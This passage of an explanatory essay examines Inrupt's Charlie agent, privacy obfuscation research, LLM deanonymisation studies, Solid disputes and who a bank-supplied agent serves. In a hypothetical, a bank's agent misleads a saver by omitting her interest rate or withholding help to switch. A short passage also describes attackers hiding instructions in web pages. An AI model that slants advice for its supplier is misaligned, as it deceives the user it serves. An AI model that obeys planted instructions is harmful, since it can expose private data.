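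*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) states the trade-off formally. For a message x that contains sensitive details, software chooses an action for each detail, such as replacing it with a placeholder or a vaguer description. Together these actions form a list a, which the software picks so as to

maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

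Here τ(x; a) is the altered message, F is the outside LLM, and R puts the original details back into the reply where it can. Priv measures privacy, Util measures usefulness, and γ is the least usefulness the user will accept. Charlie has to guess Util before sending the data, because Util depends on the reply.

Charlie could avoid Nadia's salary problem by asking the LLM for a method instead of a figure, although Inrupt does not mention such a step in its account. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that does this for financial questions. The outside LLM receives disguised numbers and writes code, which the user's own computer runs on the true numbers.

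Obfuscation is also much less useful once an agent starts acting for its user. If Charlie applies for Nadia's mortgage, it has to give the lender her real name and salary, and a "tweaked" salary could be fraud. In the 2017 note, Charlie buys shares and shops for groceries, and many such tasks need accurate details.

### How much can an LLM still work out?

Inrupt does not appear to have published any evaluation of Charlie's privacy protection. In the running-shoe demonstration, Inrupt tested whether personal data improved Charlie's advice but did not test whether an LLM could identify the runner. The best available evidence therefore comes from research on similar methods.

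The closest relative is probably a system that Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, built to clean up prompts. It encrypts details whose exact value is irrelevant to the answer, such as a card number, and turns them into others of the same format. To details whose size matters, such as age and salary, it adds random noise. The noise follows a rule called metric differential privacy, which says that for any two true values v₁ and v₂ and any altered value s,

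P(s | v₁) ≤ e^(ε·|v₁ − v₂|) · P(s | v₂)

A smaller ε means more noise. Suppose the software measures age in years and sets ε to 0.5. Any false age it sends is then at most about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely to come from a 38-year-old as from a 40-year-old, so the LLM can't reliably tell the two apart. The limit is looser for ages further apart, so the LLM can still distinguish Nadia from a pensioner and give her suitable advice.

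In tests, altering the text had little effect on the answers. An LLM's answers to questions about long documents scored 0.934 for similarity to its answers from the original text, and it made no errors on a set of retrieval tasks. But personal data is easier to protect when the task is to find a fact in a document than when the advice depends on an age limit. The system also protects only individual items such as numbers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave the problem of clues in the wording of the whole prompt to future work.

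LLMs can infer personal traits from those clues. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with about eleven comments each and labelled them by hand for traits such as age, income and location. They then had nine LLMs infer the same traits. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

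The researchers then ran a commercial anonymisation tool over the comments to remove places, ages, numbers and other details. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. Across the traits they retested, the tool cut accuracy by 41 percentage points in the easiest cases but by only about 8 points in the hardest. The labels were the researchers' own judgements, and there were few of the hardest cases. If Nadia mentions the castle and the market she passes on her way to work, changing the name of her town may do little to hide where she lives.

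In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents could go beyond guessing someone's town and find their name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave an agent web search and a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these people were probably easier to find than most because they hadn't hidden their identities.

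The same team also tested its agent on transcripts of interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before release. The agent correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong, judging by the researchers' own checks. These interviews are closer to Charlie's situation because they were conversations with an AI about the person's work. But nobody had altered the facts that remained after redaction, and one question about house deposits contains much less information than an interview or years of forum posts.

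The bigger worry is what a provider can learn from repeated queries. Li and colleagues tested this with disguised business figures from synthetic companies, whose true values they knew. Their simulated attacker was an LLM provider that knew how the disguise worked, had typical prices and margins for each sector, and could tell which queries came from the same company. After one query, three of the four disguises revealed almost nothing beyond what the attacker could already guess. They revealed more over 16 queries when the software drew a new random disguise each time. With one method, the attacker's success rate at estimating profit margins to within five percentage points rose from 25.0% to 59.4%. The released version of Prϵϵmpt also leaked significantly more over repeated queries, at least at its weaker noise settings.

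This happens because random errors average out. If Charlie adds a new random error to Nadia's salary each time, with a standard deviation of £1,000, the average of the false salaries after 16 questions has a standard error of only £250. Charlie could avoid this by always sending the same false salary, and Li and colleagues found that reusing a disguise cut the leakage substantially. But a consistent false profile would make it easier to recognise that all of Nadia's questions come from one person. Sending many users' questions through a shared account might make that harder, as long as the questions themselves don't identify her.

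Removing more information makes answers less accurate. *Need to Know* (2026) tested ways of rewriting a question before it goes to an outside LLM, with a small local model producing the final answer. On medical questions, one local model scored 60.7 for usefulness by itself, 62.8 with a cautious rewriting method and 66.7 with the new method. The cautious method often deleted facts that the answer needed, because in medicine the sensitive details tend to be the essential ones.

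On this evidence, obfuscation probably makes a single question much harder to trace, but Nadia should not count on it if she asks the same provider about her finances for a year. A proper evaluation of Charlie could use the scoring from *RAT-Bench* (2026), which has an LLM try to infer personal details from the altered text. If the LLM recovers a direct identifier such as a phone number, the benchmark sets the risk of identification at 1. Otherwise it estimates the risk from the indirect details that the LLM guessed correctly. Inrupt would need to run such a test over many linked questions and report how much worse the obfuscation made the answers.

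### Asking before sharing

Jesse Wright, a computer scientist at Oxford, has designed a different kind of Charlie, in which formal rules decide what the agent may share. *Here's Charlie!* (2024) demonstrates it with a user, Jun, who types a request for a meeting with Nigel next week. An LLM works out that the task needs Jun's calendar. A separate program then applies Jun's sharing rules, which are written in the logic language Notation3. If the rules don't already allow Nigel to read the calendar, the agent asks Jun. Nigel's agent checks that Nigel trusts Jun as a source on her own calendar, and its LLM suggests a time. Before the meeting is booked, the rules check for clashes and for Nigel's confirmation.

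The agent is meant to ask its user only when it lacks the context or confidence to act alone, and to learn from the answers. This is more practical than asking every time, and safer than leaving the whole decision to an LLM, which might misread an instruction or be tricked. Wright also suggests rules such as a daily spending limit, which could have stopped the 2017 Charlie from buying shares without asking Bob.

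But the demonstration covers one simple task, and Wright reports no measurements of how often the agent asks too much or too little. In the demonstration, Nigel's agent also receives Jun's calendar, when a few free slots would have been enough. Rules can set whether an agent may share a file, but somebody still has to work out how little of the file is enough. Inrupt's Charlie tries to reduce the data it reveals, and Wright's design controls who receives the data, so a good assistant would probably need both.

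A third approach sends out much less personal data. *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI* (Spadea, Carta and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a small LLM on the user's own device, where it reads only the relevant parts of the pod. When the user's agents deal with other people's agents, they reveal only the outcome, such as a booked time, and not the medical appointment behind it. If the user withdraws consent, the pod immediately blocks further access. The team tested parts of the system before connecting them to Solid, so it is still mostly a design. A model that fits on a laptop will also generally give weaker answers than the best outside LLMs, though it might well be good enough for Nadia's sum.

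### Are Inrupt's wallets really Solid?

All of this assumes that Inrupt's products follow the protocol they are built on, which some Solid developers dispute. When the company announced its data wallet in 2024, Schneier wrote in *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol* that it was based on the Solid architecture and that Solid was an open W3C standard, although the protocol's own draft states that it is not one. In *Inrupt's Data Wallet*, a discussion on the Solid forum, the app developer Noel De Martin objected that the wallet puts a new service between apps and the pod. Apps written for that service work only with Inrupt's wallet. Another member judged the wallet by whether people could use a pod hosted in their own basement without losing anything, and concluded that they could not.

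An Inrupt employee replied that the wallet does use a different interface, but the data ends up in a Solid pod, from which the user can share it with any Solid app. He added that the interface is public and other companies are free to support it, though Inrupt was unlikely to do that work for them. De Martin was not persuaded, and wrote that by that definition any app could become a Solid app if its developer replaced its database with a pod. His own apps worked with Inrupt's Solid server but not with the wallet service. A member with experience of corporate projects was more sympathetic, and said that large organisations would insist on an intermediary under their own control.

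Inrupt and De Martin are partly talking about different things. Inrupt has a good case that the data stays in a form other Solid apps can read, while De Martin is right that an app tied to one company's service lacks the independence that Solid promises. *Maintaining LLM conversations in Solid*, a later forum post, raises the same doubt about Charlie, although its writer had not seen how Charlie works. If Charlie does depend on the wallet service, Bob could move his data to another pod but might not be able to keep using Charlie.

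## Who supplies the agent, and whose interests it serves

If Bob might have to give up Charlie when he moves his data, it matters who supplied Charlie. The 2017 note gives no supplier or price. Inrupt plans to sell its wallet software to banks, telecoms companies, retailers and governments, which would offer Charlie to their customers and citizens.

### From wallet to assistant

Inrupt was selling to organisations before it had an assistant to offer. It launched its data wallet in July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Inrupt enters growing digital wallet market with pitch from WWW inventor*. Finextra reported that the wallet was "white-label", meaning a buyer could put its own brand on it.

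A version for AI agents, the Agentic Wallet, followed in April 2025. In *Why Agentic Wallets™?*, Bruce (2025) recalled that he and Berners-Lee had expected to wait twenty years for Charlie, but that LLMs had brought it forward by a decade. The wallet would combine public information, private records and purchases. To plan a week's meals, for example, an AI could use recipes from the web, the user's dietary restrictions and yesterday's grocery receipt.

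Bruce thought that the wallet might become the single channel through which people deal with every business, or that each business might give its customers an assistant for its own industry, so that a person has one "Charlie" for travel and another for money. He thought the second was already happening, at least as an intermediate stage, and it looks closer to what Inrupt now offers banks. In the 2017 note, by contrast, a single Charlie had information about Bob's mother-in-law when it bought shares. Using several assistants does little harm if they can all read the same pod, but if the bank and the airline each run a separate vault, Bob's data is again split into silos.

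At London Tech Week in June 2025, Berners-Lee and Bruce warned about lock-in, because the more people tell one AI system, the more they lose by switching to another. Inrupt wrote in *Unlocking AI’s Full Potential with Customer Centricity* (2025) that the Charlie of the 2017 note had "evolved into" Agentic Wallets. After the founders spoke at Web Summit in Lisbon that November, Inrupt (2026) wrote in a January post about the event that Charlie was "here now" and that leading organisations in finance, retail, telecoms and government were already implementing the approach. The post named only one company, Visa, citing an announcement about personalised shopping that Inrupt linked to Solid's principles.

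Charlie was still unreleased five months later, when Inrupt ended its account of the June 2026 demonstration in London with "Charlie is coming". Inrupt's sign-up page for Charlie says the company is working with "select companies and governments" on a release, and invites the public to register for news and the chance to become early testers. The most charitable reading is that in January Inrupt used the name for the wallet software, which it was already selling, and in June for the assistant. Even so, anyone who read the January post could reasonably have concluded that Charlie was already available.

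Inrupt has since announced a new version of its server software, which it describes in *ESS Version 3.0* as making consumer data ready for AI assistants. As of early December 2026, Inrupt does not appear to have released Charlie to the public or named a bank that offers it. The only evidence of whose interests Charlie serves is therefore still its design and sales pitch.

### "Both the bank and the consumer"

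In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa who now advises Inrupt, argues that the AI companies' agents work for the platforms. Bruce responded to Hedges in a June 2026 pitch to banks, asking the same question about Charlie and answering, "Both the bank and the consumer."

Banks have a reason to consider Charlie. In May 2026, OpenAI and Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to apps, launched a personal finance service inside ChatGPT. Bruce warns that a bank whose customers use it becomes "a ledger, not a relationship partner". With Charlie, he says, the bank gets a new channel to its customers and the right to request access to their current data. Inrupt likewise advertises its wallets to businesses as a way to "maintain direct consumer relationships despite AI platforms".

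A bank that supplies an agent often has the same interests as the customer who uses it. If the customer wants to know where last month's salary went, an accurate answer suits both, and both may prefer that OpenAI doesn't see the bank statement. Their interests conflict when the customer would be better off leaving the bank.

Nadia, the house-buyer in the earlier invented example, has £8,000 and saves £500 a month. Suppose her bank pays 1% interest and a rival pays 4%. She asks her bank's Charlie whether to move her savings. Her balance will average about £14,000 over the two years, so the rival would pay her roughly £840 more, which is more than she saves in a month and a half. If both accounts are equally safe and let her withdraw the money when she finds a house, a Charlie that worked only for Nadia would tell her to switch.

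Nadia's bank would lose a cheap deposit. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* puts European banks' revenue from such deposits at more than $100 billion. Much of that revenue comes from customers who never ask Nadia's question. Financial World reports that the average American savings account paid 0.53% when savers could get 5% or more elsewhere.

The bank's Charlie could keep her as a customer without lying. It chooses which data to send to the LLM, so it could send her balance and her goal but leave out the 1%. It could add, truthfully, that staying is less trouble. Or it could recommend the move but offer no help in opening the new account. Nothing suggests that Inrupt has built any of this into Charlie. But Bruce says Charlie can be "tuned specifically for banking customers", and the bank would presumably influence the tuning.

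Her question is also valuable to the bank. If Nadia let the bank see her conversations with Charlie, it could tell that she was thinking of leaving and offer her 3.5% to stay. That would be good for Nadia, but the bank could go on paying 1% to everyone who hadn't asked.

Regulation limits how far a bank could put its own interests ahead of its customers'. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a bank whose assistant hid an interest rate could face regulatory action. But the Duty does not make every bank a fiduciary for its customers, and a bank does not normally have to recommend a competitor.

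Hedges would say that a bank that behaved like this was throwing away its best asset. In a passage Bruce quotes, Hedges argues that a bank can gain a position competitors "cannot challenge" if it acts as a trusted steward of customers' data and does not try to make money from it. That is plausible for a bank with good rates, because an honest Charlie would give its customers a reason to stay. For a bank that depends on 1% accounts, honesty costs money this year, and customers may never reward it with loyalty.

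On this question, ChatGPT might well be the better adviser, since OpenAI has no deposits to protect. But OpenAI does sell advertising, so ChatGPT's advice could be worse if one of the banks were a sponsor. An assistant's conflicts of interest depend on what its supplier sells, so people may do best not to ask a bank's assistant about savings or a retailer's assistant about shoes.

Nadia may not be free to choose, though. American banks are blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts, even when customers have given the agents their login details, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026). The banks are also exploring controlled access. They have good reasons to be careful. Speakers at a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks had built their defences for humans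 and still had to work out how to confirm an agent's authority and who should bear the loss when it makes a mistake. But a bank that offers its own Charlie and decides which other agents to admit also has a commercial reason to keep the others out.

### Why trust Inrupt?

When Thompson interviewed the founders at VivaTech, he asked why people who don't trust a platform with their data should trust Inrupt. Bruce replied that they wouldn't need to, because Charlie would come from institutions they already trust. "You trust your bank," he said. "You have to — they've got your money." Inrupt says it doesn't see the data that passes through Charlie. The institution controls the vault, and the customer controls consent.

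This is a good answer to the question Thompson asked. If Inrupt really cannot see the data, it cannot sell it, and neither could a company that bought Inrupt. There is also some evidence that people trust banks in this way. In survey results published by Visa in July 2026, consumers rated banks as the institutions they most trusted to safeguard personal data, and 85% said they would share more with their bank if AI gave them a clear benefit. (Visa published the figures while launching an AI assistant that banks can offer under their own brands.)

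The reply leaves out the bank's own interests. People trust a bank to keep their money safe, which is different from trusting it to tell them when their money would earn more elsewhere. "You have to" also describes dependence more than trust. The argument is weaker for some of Inrupt's other intended customers, such as shoe shops, which people don't have to trust.

Bruce's reply also leaves unclear how much the bank can see. Charlie stores what it learns about its user in the vault, including a record of their conversations with AI. A bank needs the customer's consent to use that record, but Inrupt has not explained in its public descriptions of Charlie whether the bank's administrators could read it without asking.

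### How far Solid has spread

Bob could avoid some of these conflicts by renting a pod from a company that sells nothing else, but he would have had few choices in 2024. Berners-Lee (2024) wrote in *The Vision of a new World* that nobody was running a public pod platform equivalent to Dropbox. He mentioned two smaller pod services, DataPod and Use.ID, and a community server meant for research and experiments. He also wrote that the Flemish government was providing pods for its citizens, but "only using it for a limited number of things".

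Inrupt had hoped for faster progress. In January 2021, Bruce said that Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the BBC and the government of Flanders had signed up as pilot customers, and that he hoped to announce many more by April, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The NHS pilot was meant to bring a patient's medical records together in one place that the patient controlled.

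Of the three, only Flanders appears to have gone on to provide pods to the public. The NHS and BBC pilots do not seem to have become services that most patients or viewers could use. In his 2024 note, Berners-Lee still cited work on Solid by the firm Janeiro Digital with the NHS, but he did not mention the BBC. Smaller projects continue, such as PASS, a pod-based wallet in which homeless people can keep vital records and choose which services may see them. The Solid newsletter announced a demonstration of PASS in September 2025.

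Berners-Lee says Solid started slowly because its value comes from connections between apps. If n apps can all use each other's data, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or one pair for two apps and 190 for twenty. The first person to get a pod for a single app sees almost none of this benefit. Berners-Lee adds that people keep telling him to pick one killer app, but everyone has a different one in mind.

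The best argument for selling through banks is that a large bank could give millions of people a vault with useful data already in it, which no volunteer project is likely to do. But a bank that supplies the vault also has its own interests.

In the same note, Berners-Lee listed other ways to pay for pods. A provider could offer free storage and charge heavy users. An internet company or an alumni club could include a pod with a subscription or membership. Users could also form a co-operative and share the costs. A co-operative seems closest to the original idea of Charlie, because the people it served would own it, but it would have to find members without a bank's customer list.

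### Muse and OpenClaw

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has no such difficulty finding users. It launched Muse, an autonomous personal AI agent, in September 2026, according to a picture caption in Komaitis and Chowdhury's article. ClawBeat's *The agentic web is here* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an MIT Technology Review article, lists Muse with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's agents among tools that are gaining access to personal data.

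A platform agent is easy to start using, and its supplier may already know a good deal about the user. Muse resembles what Bob was fed up with in 2017, since Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. That gives Meta a motive to slant Muse's advice but doesn't show that it has done so. The flight and e-book experiments don't show it either, because they tested other models under instructions written by researchers.

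Platform agents also had a long lead before Muse appeared. In June 2026, Perplexity's Comet browser generated 47.6% of the agent traffic measured by the security company HUMAN, Anthropic's Claude 20.8%, and OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent together 23.5% (Le Hegaret, 2026, *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*). These figures cover only HUMAN's network and might miss agents running on home computers.

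OpenClaw, an agent of that kind, is free, open-source software that people install on their own machines, connect to an LLM of their choice and instruct through ordinary chat apps. Bob would write its standing instructions himself, with no bank or advertiser as an intermediary. This route does the most of the three to remove the conflict of interest behind Berners-Lee's first premise.

Bob would also have to run the agent. He would pay for the LLM, install the updates and deal with the consequences if the agent deleted his email. Unless he also ran the LLM at home, his questions would still go to an AI company, and he would have to disguise his data himself if he wanted it disguised. Le Hegaret also describes how an attacker can hide instructions in the ordinary text of a web page. An agent that reads the page may follow them while it has access to private data. Bob would have to guard against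 this in his spare time, without the security team that a bank has.

The routes can be combined. An Inrupt employee told the forum that the data in a bank's vault sits in a Solid pod that any Solid app can read. If so, Nadia could leave her data there and have a different agent read it when she has a question about savings. The bank would supply the storage and someone else the advice, which is close to Solid's original purpose. This would do more for Nadia than a promise that one agent can serve both sides, but it would work only if banks gave other agents access.

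### A W3C for AI

Berners-Lee does not expect companies to open their platforms without pressure. In his 2024 note, he imagines Facebook and LinkedIn becoming compatible with Solid because users and governments have pushed them, perhaps through legislation. In June 2026, he told AFP that AI would benefit from regulation. He also complained that AI has nothing like the World Wide Web Consortium, which he founded in 1994 to develop the web's standards, and that AI's pioneers have therefore missed the benefits of collaboration.

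For AI agents, this is only partly true. Komaitis and Chowdhury point to the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, and to Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies work together. Google created Agent2Agent, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. These protocols help agents communicate, but there is still no shared model of who is accountable for what the agents do.

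The W3C began to address that problem in October 2026. Le Hegaret, its vice-president for technical strategy, published his paper on 20 October as a basis for discussion at the consortium's annual meeting. KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026), a German trade report, summarises its main proposals. The W3C would set up an Agentic Web Working Group on the security, privacy and identity of agents. An agent would need a person's real consent before doing anything consequential, and the person could see what it had done, undo it where possible, and withdraw its authority. For payments, the paper proposes spending limits, permissions that users can revoke, clear receipts and a way to complain.

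Another proposal would let agents prove who they act for without knowing that person's passwords, which would help answer one of the banks' two questions. The paper also opposes agents that work only with their suppliers' partners, and warns that people who have to click "OK" at every step will eventually click without looking.

These are proposals for discussion, and standards usually take years. Only 2.3% of the agent visits in HUMAN's June figures reached a checkout or payment page, so there may still be time to agree on rules before agents do much of people's shopping. *Reflections from TPAC 2026* (de Vries, 2026) reports broad consensus at the annual meeting to form the working group. *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the group's charter as still only a proposal in mid-November.

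A second W3C document, *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), bears more directly on Nadia's bank. It defines a user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user. Browsers are the most familiar kind, but the definition also covers AI systems that perform tasks on the web. A user agent owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty, as summarised in W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026), requires the agent to put the user's interests above those of its implementer and everyone else, and not to obstruct a user who wants to switch or take their data elsewhere.

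By that standard, a Charlie covered by the definition would have to put the consumer before the bank whenever their interests differed. But the document is a nonbinding Group Note, which neither the W3C nor its members endorse. The history of browsers also gives some reason for caution. Google, which employs Yasskin, makes Chrome, the most popular browser, and earns a great deal of money from advertising. Advertisers use third-party cookies to follow people between sites. Google spent years planning to remove these cookies from Chrome, then kept them.

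Some parts of an application may be user agents while others are not, and the parts that clearly show only the application's own content can act on its owner's behalf. A bank could try to argue that Charlie is one of those parts because it is inside the bank's app and discussing the bank's accounts. That argument would be much harder to maintain once Nadia asked about the rival's rate and Charlie looked it up on the rival's website.
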